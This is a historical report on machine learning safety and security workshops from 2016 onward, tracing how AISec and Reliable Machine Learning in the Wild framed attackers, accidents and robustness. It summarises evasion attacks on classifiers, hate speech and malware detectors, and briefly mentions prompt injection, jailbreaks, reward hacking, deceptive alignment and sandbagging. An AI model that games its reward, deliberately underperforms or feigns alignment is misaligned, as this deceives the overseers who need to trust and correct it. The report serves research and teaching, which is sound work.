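# Machine Learning Safety and Machine Learning Security Workshops, 2016 to 2022

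## Safety, security and the role of workshops in machine learning research

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Examples include spam filters that learn from labelled emails and networks that learn to name the objects in photographs. These systems can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. By 2016, researchers used "security" for the study of harm caused by attackers and "safety" mostly for the study of harm that nobody intended, such as when a designer chooses a bad goal for a system or trains it on data very different from what it later encounters.

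Safety and security researchers did much of their organising in workshops, which are small meetings, usually a day long, held alongside a large conference. Safety workshops mostly met at the main machine learning conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018). Security workshops met mainly at computer security conferences and, increasingly, at machine learning conferences as well.

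### Security and the attacker

Machine learning security is the study of how people can attack and defend learned systems. It differs from machine learning for security, which is the use of learned systems to detect malware, spam or intrusions. The two subjects developed together because systems such as spam filters are deployed against people who want to get past them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how spammers responded to text filters in 2005 by putting their messages inside images, then added random noise to the images once filters could read the text in them. Biggio and Roli warn that a learned component can itself become the weakest link in the system it protects.

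Biggio and Roli date the start of this field to 2004, ten years earlier than many papers on deep learning do. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who pays a cost for each change to a message and profits if the message gets through. They assumed that each player knew the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon dropped that assumption and studied how much an attacker could learn about a filter by reverse engineering it. Most of this early work dealt with linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended the attack to non-linear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they put online in 2017. Their method changes a malicious sample step by step in the direction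 that most lowers the classifier's score for maliciousness, and stops at a set distance from the original. They found detectors of malicious PDF files easy to evade with this method. At the end of 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that deep networks for image recognition had the same weakness. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples, which became the usual name.

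Dalvi and colleagues also explained why an attacker needs separate treatment. Machine learning researchers already knew about distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Dalvi and colleagues argued that adapting to gradual change does not solve the spam problem, because spammers change their messages in response to the classifier. Much of the later distance between the two communities comes from this difference, since a method that copes well with fog on a camera lens may do nothing against a person looking for the one input that breaks it.

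Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In Biggio and Roli's version, the attacker may want to evade detection, make the system useless for its legitimate users, or extract private information from it. The attacker's knowledge can range from everything (the training data, the algorithm and the final parameters) to only the answers that the system returns to queries. Biggio and Roli note that even in the second case, called a black-box attack, the attacker knows something, because anyone attacking an animal classifier can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals. The main distinction in what attackers can do is between evasion, which alters only the inputs to a finished system, and data poisoning, which alters training data to change what a model learns. The domain also limits the attacker's changes, since a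 disguised virus must still run to be useful.

The threat model also determines what guarantees a defence can provide. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed on a given input, but the proof does not cover other kinds of attack.

### An adversarial example in numbers

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its predicted label, and for every network and image they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as large made the digits barely legible, but about half of them still got the right label.

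Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Take a classifier with 100 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results; a total above zero means "cat" and a total below zero means "dog". Suppose that half the weights are +0.5 and half are −0.5, and that a picture has brightness 0.48 wherever the weight is positive and 0.52 wherever it is negative. The score is

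0.5 × (50 × 0.48 − 50 × 0.52) = −1,

so the answer is "dog". The usual conversion of a score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), gives "cat" a 27% chance.

Now an attacker who knows the weights raises every positively weighted pixel by 0.05 and lowers every negatively weighted one by 0.05. No pixel has moved by more than a twentieth of its range, but all the movements push the score the same way:

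0.5 × (50 × 0.53 − 50 × 0.47) = +1.5.

The classifier now gives "cat" an 82% chance.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of *n* inputs may change by at most ε, and the weights have average size *m*, the attacker can shift the score by ε × *m* × *n*. In the example that is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5. The same change per input would shift the score by only 0.25 with 10 inputs, but by 250 with 10,000, so classifiers with more inputs are more vulnerable. Random changes do much less harm because they mostly cancel. If the direction of each change in the example were random, the score would typically move by about 0.25 in either direction, far too little to turn the dog into a cat. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary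 digits, and on 99% after they shifted the pixels by 0.25 in the worst direction.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because deep networks also behave almost linearly around any given input. This claim has held up less well. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found considerable non-linear behaviour close to ordinary inputs, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic above is exact for linear classifiers but at best a rough approximation for deep networks.

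Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as counter-intuitive properties and blind spots of neural networks, and their paper did not describe an attacker. Security researchers could read the result as a vulnerability that an attacker might exploit, while those interested in reliability could read it as evidence that networks had not learned what their test scores suggested. Both readings were possible by 2016, and workshops on security and on reliability took up adversarial examples.

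### Safety as the prevention of accidents

The meaning of safety was less settled. Part of the public discussion concerned existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), and many machine learning researchers wanted no involvement in it. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on such risks, Conn (2016) recalled hearing researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI insist that talks should cover only short-term issues.

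In June 2016, the month of the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop at ICML, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley offered a way around this dispute. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed discussing accidents in present-day systems, which they said could be done productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines. Olah (2016) announced the paper in a Google post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative. OpenAI's companion post, *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, described preventing accidents as getting AI systems to do what people actually want. This is close to what researchers now call alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

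The paper's abstract defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poorly designed AI systems. The introduction narrows this to harm that arises when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other implementation mistakes. A later, looser definition covers cases where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Read literally, this would include a face recognition system that a burglar fools with a printed mask. The introduction's definition excludes that case because it attributes the harm to mistakes in how people built the system.

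Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the process went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective. The robot may then knock over a vase because its instructions don't mention vases (a negative side effect), or close its eyes so that it sees no mess. Closing its eyes is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designer wanted. Second, the objective may be right but impractical to check often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people can't answer a question about every object on the floor. Third, the objective may be right but the learning poor. The robot may try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked well in a factory, which is a case of distribution shift.

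Amodei and colleagues discussed security near the end of the paper, under a heading for related problems, alongside privacy, fairness, transparency and policy. They posed the question "What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?" and cited earlier work on attacks, including a 2010 article by Barreno and others titled *The security of machine learning*. They listed abuse separately, explaining in a footnote that security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool face recognition, while abuse concerns attacks by a system the criminal controls, such as one trained to break into websites. They called all these topics urgent and said that many overlapped with accidents, but did not include them among their five problems.

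Safety and security research overlapped. In its section on reward hacking, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) observes that a designer may need a learned model to judge whether a robot has met an abstract goal, and that adversarial examples can fool such a model. The robot can find these inputs through its own search for reward, without an outside attacker, and the paper describes the learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function. The suggested remedies include isolating the robot from its reward signal in a sandbox, an idea from security, and training the judge on adversarial examples. Safety and security researchers could therefore face the same technical problem, whether the errors were found by an attacker or by the system's own search for reward.

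Later writers drew the boundary between safety and security differently. Safety researchers came to divide their field into specification (stating the right goal), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system). Robustness covers deliberate attacks as well as natural disturbances such as bad weather. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 focus on accidents with a 2022 agenda by Hendrycks and others, who counted monitoring and the wider setting of a system as part of safety, including cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse.

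### How a workshop comes about

ICML asked people proposing workshops for its 2016 meeting to submit a title, a topic, a motivation, short biographies, a list of invited speakers, a tentative schedule and a note on whether they had secured funding. Proposals were due on 12 February, and the workshop chairs and conference organisers announced their choices on 18 March. Organisers of accepted workshops controlled the content and format largely independently of the main conference, and had to maintain a website.

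The organisers then publish a call for papers, in which they state their subject and the kinds of submission they want. ICML suggested 2 May as the submission deadline and 16 May for notifying authors. Two weeks allow only a light review, and ICML in any case described workshops as places for work in progress. The workshop itself could include up to seven hours of talks, panels and posters.

NIPS ran its workshops in much the same way that year. It described them as an informal forum, welcomed controversial subjects, and favoured proposals with confirmed speakers, contributed papers and plenty of time for discussion. It did not pay speakers' travel costs, but noted that some workshops had raised outside money to bring speakers in, which gave funders a way to support subjects they cared about.

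Neither call mentions published proceedings. Workshops at these conferences were usually non-archival, meaning they had no formal proceedings and accepted papers did not count as publications. An author could present unfinished work at a workshop and later submit the completed version to a main conference. Practice varied by field, and CVPR, the main computer vision conference, distributed electronic proceedings for its 2016 workshops.

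Workshops at security conferences are more often archival, meaning that their papers count as formal publications. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), for example, publishes the proceedings of AISec, the security community's workshop on artificial intelligence, which began in 2008. Authors cannot normally publish the same paper twice, so they have reason to submit finished work, and reviewers have reason to be stricter. Anyone can also look up an AISec paper years later, while the record of a non-archival workshop may depend on whether somebody kept its website running.

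### What a call for papers can show

A workshop's call for papers is good evidence of what its organisers regarded as their subject. It carries a date, and the organisers had to choose which problems to name, which neighbouring fields to invite and which terms to use. When one call lists attackers and another lists accidents, the difference reflects a decision by people who knew the field.

A workshop's call for papers is much weaker evidence of what a community worked on than a list of accepted papers or a programme, where one survives. At ICML in 2016 the chairs picked workshops more than six weeks before papers were due, so they were judging a plan. Organisers want submissions, so they have reason to list more topics than they expect to fill, and some of those topics may have drawn no papers. Accepted papers may also cover subjects the call never mentioned. A call also reflects the views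 of only a few people. In 2016 IJCAI, a general AI conference, asked for organising committees of two to four people, not all from one institution.

The term "adversarial training" can also mislead, because it has been used in two senses. Goodfellow and colleagues used it for training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. In December 2016, NIPS hosted a one-day workshop on adversarial training that was about generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial samples and another learns to tell them from real ones. The workshop's description mentions attacks on learning machines only in a parenthesis.

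## AISec, the security community's workshop on artificial intelligence

ACM has held AISec, its Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, alongside its Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) since 2008. Reviewing takes longer than at the machine learning workshops. For AISec (2016), authors had to submit by 3 August and learned the outcome on 5 September, whereas ICML suggested two weeks for its workshops that year. For AISec (2017), reviewers read anonymous papers of up to ten pages, and authors could answer the reviews before the final decision.

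The workshop stayed small while submissions grew. ACM's *AISec'20* (2020) lists 15 submissions in 2010, 24 in 2014 and 38 in 2016. The organisers accepted between nine and twelve papers in every year listed, so the acceptance rate fell from 67% in 2010 to 28% in 2018. Afroz, Biggio and colleagues (2019) reported in *Proceedings of the 12th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* that they accepted 10 of 40 submissions. In 2020, when the workshop met online, submissions fell to 28 and the organisers accepted 11.

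To get around the ban on publishing the same paper twice, the 2014 organisers invited presentation-only papers, which could be under review elsewhere or already published that year. The organisers gave these a light review and left them out of the proceedings. The 2017 organisers kept the option and added five-minute "lightning" talks on unfinished work.

Battista Biggio, co-author of the early attacks on PDF malware detectors, was one of the four organisers in 2017. The others came from LinkedIn, Google and the University of Michigan. AISec was an academic workshop, but 11 of the 29 members of its programme committee worked at companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Craigslist, which had to deal with spam and fraud.

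### Secure learning and the gap between two fields

The organisers justified the workshop by saying that security researchers and learning researchers ignored each other. *10th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2017)* (2017), the summary in that year's proceedings, says that security researchers usually treated learning components as "black-box solvers" and that learning researchers seldom considered the security or privacy implications of their algorithms while designing them. The organisers called research at the intersection of the two fields "secure learning".

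"Black box" here means that a researcher could look inside the model but doesn't, whereas in "black-box attack" it refers to how little the attacker can see. Security researchers and learning researchers might both leave out the attacker. A security researcher might train a standard classifier on a collection of spam and report its accuracy without asking what spammers will do once the filter is running. A learning researcher might invent a better classifier and measure its average error on a fixed test set, where nobody has a reason to make it fail.

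This is a gap between security and machine learning. The organisers did not mention a third group of researchers concerned with accidents, and the wording hardly changed as such a group began to hold workshops. Almost the same passage appeared in *7th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2014), two years before the first safety workshop at ICML, and again in the 2016 call. The 2014 organisers already used the term "secure learning". They cited a week-long workshop at Dagstuhl castle in Germany and the fifth AISec, which followed it, as signs of growing interest in the subject. They attributed that interest to learning's role in making sense of very large data sets, its use by companies such as Google and Amazon, and their customers' growing exposure to it.

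Organisers have an interest in describing such a gap as wide, and in 2014 and 2016 they called AISec the "sole long-running venue" for the topic. But some evidence from outside the organising committee supports them. In *Mind the Gap*, a paper at the 2020 AISec, Smith and colleagues compared what machine learning researchers and malware analysts wanted from malware data. The machine learning researchers had concentrated on detection, partly because of the data they had, while analysts also wanted to know what a malicious program does. Smith and colleagues relabelled existing data with behaviours taken from analysts' reports, then tested whether a model could identify the behaviour of a malware family it had not seen in training. Its accuracy was 57% to 84%, no better than always guessing the most common answer. They concluded the task needed more data and techniques designed for malware.

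By then the introductions no longer included the complaint about two inattentive communities. Afroz and colleagues described AISec in 2019 as a place that merged practical security problems with advances in machine learning, and the 2020 preface repeated this description. Other workshops had also taken up the subject, including the Deep Learning and Security Workshop (DLS), which aimed to combine the use of deep learning for security with the security of deep learning itself.

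### What the calls added and dropped

The organisers of AISec (2014) sorted their topics under three headings. Theoretical topics included adversarial learning, robust statistics (methods that still work when some of the data is corrupt) and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. Security applications included spam, phishing, botnets, intrusions and malware. The last heading, security-related AI problems, had the same ten topics in 2014, 2016 and 2017, from the design of CAPTCHAs to automated searches for software vulnerabilities.

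The rest of the list changed only modestly. In 2016 the organisers added the economics of security and a special topic on machine learning "at massive scale", which covered high-throughput abuse detection and defence against well-resourced attackers. The special topic replaced an emphasis on differential privacy, which the 2014 organisers had encouraged after what they called a surge in its use. In 2017 the organisers dropped the special topic and returned big data analytics, which had moved there in 2016, to security applications. They also removed authorship identification and added user authentication, security in social networks, and data anonymisation and de-anonymisation. The last of these may well have absorbed authorship identification, since a 2018 paper on identifying programmers from their code described its subject as de-anonymisation.

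The 2014 call opened by citing the role of AI algorithms in critical infrastructure such as electrical grids, road networks and healthcare, a reason the organisers did not use in 2016 or 2017. Failures in such systems matter whether or not an attacker causes them, so this reason could have led the workshop towards safety. In 2017 the organisers began with the growing use of AI to solve security and privacy problems, and with adversaries who "may attempt to mislead or evade intelligent machines".

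Adversarial learning was the first topic listed in the 2014, 2016 and 2017 calls, but none of them mentioned deep learning, even though Szegedy and colleagues had reported adversarial examples at the end of 2013. The phrase had appeared by 2019, when the workshop's announcement, published by Help Net Security as *ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISEC) 2019* (2019), said that the spread of deep learning had made the research more important because deep learning's security properties are hard to reason about directly. The 2020 summary, *AISec'20* (2020), contains the same sentence. Since AISec began with spam and malware, its organisers had a working definition of the subject well before neural networks became dominant, and they added deep networks to it as one more kind of system to attack and defend.

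The order of the sessions also changed. Privacy-preserving machine learning came first in the 2019 proceedings, according to dblp's *12th AISec@CCS 2019* (2019). Adversarial machine learning came first in 2020 and, according to dblp's *14th AISec@CCS 2021* (2021), again in 2021. Privacy was first again in 2022.

### Counting the papers

Sorting AISec papers into machine learning for security and security of machine learning takes some judgement, because some papers, such as one on a malware detector that resists tampering, belong to both. A workable rule is to count a paper as security of machine learning if it is mainly about how to attack or protect a learned system, whatever that system is for.

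ACM's *AISec ’18* (2018) lists nine papers in four sessions. The three in the adversarial session are about the security of machine learning. The other six use machine learning for security. Two improve tools that search programs for bugs, two detect fraudulent devices and malicious web certificates, one identifies who wrote anonymous code, and one breaks image CAPTCHAs. The CAPTCHA paper fits this group least well because it uses computer vision to attack. It reports that all ten of the real-world CAPTCHAs tested were vulnerable.

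By the rule above, eight of the eleven papers in 2020 are about the security of machine learning. Four are from the session on adversarial machine learning. Two are from the four-paper session on malware detection and are about evading detectors and hardening them. The other two are from the last session, which had three papers on machine learning for security and privacy. One removes the effects of poisoned training data, and the other protects a commercial model's parameters from the customer who runs it.

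ACM's *AISec'22* (2022) lists 14 papers, four on using machine learning for cybersecurity, five on adversarial machine learning and five on privacy. Three of the privacy papers concern membership inference, an attack to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The other two concern federated learning, in which a server combines models that users have trained on their own data.

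| Year | Papers | Machine learning for security | Making a model err, and defences | Privacy and confidentiality of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2020 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The share of papers on the security of machine learning rose from a third in 2018 to about 70% in 2020 and 2022. Half of the 2022 papers on the security of machine learning were about privacy. Without them, the 2022 share would be five out of nine, or 56%, still well above the 2018 share. The counts are small, and reclassifying a single paper, such as the one on CAPTCHAs, would change the 2018 share by 11 percentage points. It is also unclear from these counts whether authors or reviewers drove the change.

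### Hate speech filters, grey images and malware traffic

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is: Evading Hate Speech Detection*, rebuilt seven published hate speech detectors. Without an attacker, each did well only on the type of data it had been trained on, and the choice of model mattered less than the type of data and the labeling criteria. They then automatically altered hateful messages with small changes to spelling and spacing or a few harmless extra words, and all seven detectors proved brittle. A combination of these changes also worked against Google Perspective, a commercial service.

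Training on altered messages helped but did not fully stop the attacks. Systems that read text character by character held up better than systems that read whole words, perhaps because a misspelt word is an unknown word to a system that reads whole words. The study is useful for comparing safety and security because it contains both a safety failure and a security failure. The weakness on unfamiliar data is an example of distribution shift, and a safety workshop could have accepted that half of the paper on its own.

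Most research on adversarial examples required the altered image to look like the original. In *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Du and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an attacker often doesn't care what the image looks like, and that preserving the resemblance is one of the main reasons black-box attacks need so many queries. When they dropped the requirement and started from a plain grey image, they could make a standard image classifier give any label they chose after 1,701 queries on average, with a 100% success rate. They also fooled two commercial recognition services. Security researchers care less about why a network labels a grey image as an animal than about whether an attacker could make 1,701 queries without being noticed or running up a large bill.

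The domain can also limit an attacker. Biggio and Roli noted, for example, that a disguised virus must still run. Novo and Morla (2020) tested the effect of such limits in *Flow-based Detection and Proxy-based Evasion of Encrypted Malware C2 Traffic*. They trained a neural network to detect the encrypted traffic between infected computers and the criminals who control them, using summary features such as those of a connection's flow. An attacker who altered the features directly evaded the detector at a high rate. The rate fell significantly when the attacker had to produce real traffic with those features, because only some of them can be changed. Novo and Morla then retrained the detector on successive attacks and reached what they called a level playing field, in which no detector in the set was best against every attack and no attack was best against every detector.

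Several AISec papers looked for weaknesses in defences that other researchers had proposed. In 2018 Hashemi, Cusack and Keller attacked four defences that hide the information attackers use to choose their changes to an input, and showed that an attacker needed little or no knowledge of the defence to get round them. In 2020 Liao and colleagues designed attacks against a defence that transforms an image in several ways and combines the answers of several models. They found that its protection was limited and came mainly from transformations that discard information. Adding more models did not increase the protection. Certified defences were one response. Also in 2020, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a detector of adversarial examples with a theoretical guarantee for changes within certain sizes.

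### Papernot's keynote of 2018

Nicolas Papernot gave the 2018 keynote, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. He examined threats to machine learning using the principles for designing secure computer systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. These include denying access unless there is a reason to grant it. Papernot used the principles to choose three directions for research.

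Papernot wanted systems to keep reliable records of compromise. A company that cannot tell when someone has fooled its model does not know how often attackers exploit the weaknesses that researchers publish. He connected good records with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, which holds that a protection works only if people are willing to use it. He also wanted systems to check inputs before acting on them. Fail-safe defaults require this check because a model that answers every input, however strange, has no safe state to fall back on.

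Papernot's last direction was formal frameworks for security and privacy. He argued that researchers should try to align machine learning's usual aim of doing well on new data with robustness and privacy, because companies have a reason to leave out a defence that reduces accuracy. Much of his advice would be familiar to a safety researcher, especially on monitoring and safe fallbacks. However, his reasons for it came from the history of computer security, and the vulnerabilities he discussed were ones that an adversary exploits.

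### Alignment, rewards and unintended failure

Neither the topic lists of 2016 and 2017 nor the scope statements of 2019 and 2020 mention alignment, misspecified rewards or unintended failures. The closest wording is in the 2016 introduction, where the organisers wrote that learning technologies need securing "to prevent them from misbehaving or leaking information to an adversary". They were describing security and privacy vulnerabilities, though "misbehaving" could in principle include accidents.

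The 34 papers from 2018, 2020 and 2022 support the same conclusion, since none of their abstracts discusses reward hacking or how to make a system pursue its designers' goals. Some do discuss ordinary failure, mostly as part of building a security tool, as with Gröndahl and colleagues' test on unfamiliar data. In another example, *Bridging Automated to Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train agents that defend simulated computer networks. No version of the method was best in every network, and how well the agents coped with networks they had not seen depended on how the designers represented the network's state and updated what the agents had learned. A safety researcher would recognise this problem, but Applebaum and colleagues were trying to build a better defender.

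The absence is not surprising, because AISec's organisers defined the workshop's subject by the presence of an adversary, and reward hacking has no outside adversary. Amodei and colleagues had linked reward hacking to adversarial examples, which gave the organisers a technical reason to invite such work, but nothing in these calls suggests that they acted on it.

### Safety in the calls of 2024 to 2026

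Large language models brought the vocabularies of safety and security closer. The 16th AISec workshop, in 2023, gave its best paper award to Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues for a study of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model will later read. The programme also included one paper with "safety" in its title, on reinforcement learning. The call for the 17th workshop, in 2024, included four topics that were not on the 2017 list: the security of deep learning systems, the confidentiality of models, the misuse of AI for hacking or deepfakes, and "Safety and ethical issues of Generative AI".

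The organisers kept the safety topic for AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) and added the security of AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Of the 24 accepted papers, three had prompt injection in their titles and two had jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Jailbreaks are a topic for both communities because safety researchers often designed the rules under attack. The workshop still covered phishing, fraud in cryptocurrency transactions and suspicious logins, and a paper on phishing emails won the best paper award.

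The next AISec, the *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*, is due to take place in The Hague on 15 November 2026. Its call for papers has a new heading, "AI Safety and Trustworthiness", with ten topics. They include alignment failures, specification gaming (a wider term for reward hacking) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). They also include deceptive alignment, where a system only appears to share its designers' goals, and sandbagging, where it deliberately does badly on a test. Most of these problems can arise without an outside attacker.

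The programme has changed less than the call for papers. The organisers have scheduled 15 papers on AI for security and privacy in the morning and 24 on the security and privacy of AI in the afternoon, with no session on safety. Alexandra Dmitrienko's afternoon keynote will cover how attackers can break a model's alignment by manipulating the parts its safeguards depend on. One runner-up for the paper awards, on whether AI agents "Preserve Engagement Boundaries Under Goal Pressure", comes closer to the concerns of safety researchers. It is in the morning session, with the papers on using AI for security.

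## Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, 2016 to 2017

Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and five colleagues held a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. They started from the problem of a system that does well in tests and then has to work in a different setting, whereas AISec's organisers had started from the problem of an attacker. Steinhardt and Adrian Weller of Cambridge, with a changing group of co-organisers, repeated the workshop at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016 and at ICML in Sydney on 11 August 2017.

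In the call for papers for the first edition, Steinhardt (2016) asked how to be confident that a system that performed well in the past will keep doing so on new and possibly adversarial inputs. The examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, where one failure can kill someone.

### How the three calls divided the subject

The organisers of the first edition named three aspects of the problem. Robustness meant coping with new or adversarial inputs, and acting cautiously on bad inputs when failure would have serious consequences. Adaptation meant detecting changes in the environment and adjusting to them. Monitoring meant letting people judge whether a large system still works and intervene when it doesn't.

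For NIPS the organisers added awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it can no longer make reliable predictions. They moved part of this topic from robustness, which in April had included the question about spotting strange inputs and responding conservatively. Steinhardt (2016), in the second *CfP*, also listed value learning, which covers how a system can learn what people care about and how it should act while unsure. The shorter description in NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists only the other four topics.

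ICML's 2017 listing, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, no longer includes monitoring among its main topics, which are robustness, awareness and adaptation. It mentions monitoring only in a sentence about the human factors that affect it. However, Weller (2017), in *CfP*, the longer call for the same edition, kept the monitoring questions from the year before and added headings for value alignment, reward hacking and human factors.

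| | ICML, June 2016 | NIPS, December 2016 | ICML, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspects in the short description | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring | Robustness, awareness, adaptation |
| Extra headings in the full call | None | Value learning | Monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |
| Named under robustness beside adversaries | New inputs, data shaped by the system or by other agents | Distribution shift, misspecified models, corrupted data | Distribution shift, misspecified models, corrupted data |

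Questions about objectives grew the most. In April 2016 the organisers raised the subject only under adaptation, asking how a system should act in a radically new situation when it is uncertain about its loss function, the measure of error it tries to reduce. By July 2017 they had two headings on the subject and pointed authors to an OpenAI post about faulty reward functions, in which a program playing a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles and never finished the race.

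### The attacker as one source of bad inputs

The first call listed adversarial inputs under robustness, and misspecified models and differences between training and test data under adaptation. A misspecified model is one whose assumptions don't fit the world, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. From the second edition onwards, the short descriptions listed all of these, plus corrupted data, in parentheses after the word "robustness".

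The items in that parenthesis all present a system with something its training has not prepared it for. An organiser who cares about reliability can reasonably group them by this effect and set aside the cause. In some cases the cause makes no difference. For the cat-and-dog classifier in the first section of this report, changes of up to 0.05 per pixel could shift the score by at most 2.5. A picture with a score of −3 is therefore still classified as a dog after any such change, whether a dirty lens or an attacker caused it.

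The grouping works less well for a picture with a score of −1. A designer who tested the system with random noise would conclude that the picture was safe, but an attacker could still make the system classify it as a cat. Unlike a dirty lens, attackers also respond to defences, as Dalvi and colleagues had pointed out in 2004. A paper could therefore answer the robustness questions well and still be useless against an attacker.

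Grouping by effect also leaves out attackers who never send a bad input. Membership inference, for example, needs only ordinary queries. Privacy was a standing topic at AISec, but none of the three Reliable Machine Learning calls mentions it. In Sydney, a separate workshop on the same day, Private and Secure Machine Learning, covered differential privacy and cryptography (ICML, 2017).

The calls also cover people who adapt to a system without attacking it. From NIPS onwards the organisers asked what to do when users respond to a system and "might also behave strategically". If a bank scores loan applicants partly on how many credit cards they hold, applicants will cancel cards, and the bank's old data will no longer describe them. In 2017 the organisers also asked, under human factors, what happens if the people dealing with a system are "suboptimal or even adversarial". This matters for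 any system that learns its values from people, because some of those people could be malicious.

### Why "reliable"

The organisers did not explain their title in any of the three calls, so any account of why they avoided "safety" is inference. The first edition's six organisers wrote that they wanted principled approaches that would keep AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run", a phrase they also used in their entry for ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016). Two of them, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley concerned with existential risk from advanced AI. The others were Steinhardt, Weller, Percy Liang of Stanford and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University.

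The phrase "robust and beneficial" was already in use by January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The phrase does not appear in the later calls. Critch and Taylor also did not organise the later editions, though that may be a coincidence.

The organisers may have chosen the word "reliable" for tactical reasons. Many machine learning researchers disliked talk of superintelligence, and an engineer at Google could more easily justify attending a workshop on reliability. The sponsorship gives this explanation some support, since the NIPS edition received money from the Open Philanthropy Project, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER later wrote that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field".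 This is the closest thing to a stated motive, but it comes from a sponsor, and the organisers may have seen things differently.

The organizers may instead have meant "reliable" literally, which seems at least as likely. Taylor et al. (2016), a MIRI paper that Critch co-wrote, describes an advanced system asked to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The system might propose filling the world with robotic laboratories, which would run experiments quickly and do great damage to the biosphere. Taylor and Critch wanted to know how to design systems that "reliably act" in the way people would want. On this view alignment is itself a reliability problem, so a workshop on reliability could cover it openly.

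The organisers were fairly open about their connections, and printed the MIRI affiliations and the sponsors' names. In the second call they wrote of "guaranteeing the safety" of high-stakes applications and of wanting to strengthen "reliability engineering", an older discipline that studies how and how often machines fail. Steinhardt also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A broad title probably suited people who believed that near-term and long-term failures had common causes. By the end of 2017 the long-term part had a separate venue, the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop, which the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* calls a "more long-term-focused version" of this one.

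### The programme in Barcelona

NIPS (2016) printed a full schedule for the December workshop, with seven half-hour invited talks and five fifteen-minute contributed talks. The day began with engineering talks by Martin Zinkevich of Google, who gave "Rules for Reliable Machine Learning", and D. Sculley, also of Google, who presented a rubric for scoring systems in production. Later in the morning, the statistician Jennifer Hill drew lessons from a competition on causal inference, and a contributed talk was about distribution shift.

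The abstract of Yishay Mansour's talk gives the clearest treatment of an attacker. He modelled prediction as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An adversary picks a rule from a finite list for corrupting what the predictor sees, and the predictor tries to work out the true state of the world. The adversary must pick the rule before seeing the uncorrupted input in one version of the game, and after seeing it in the other.

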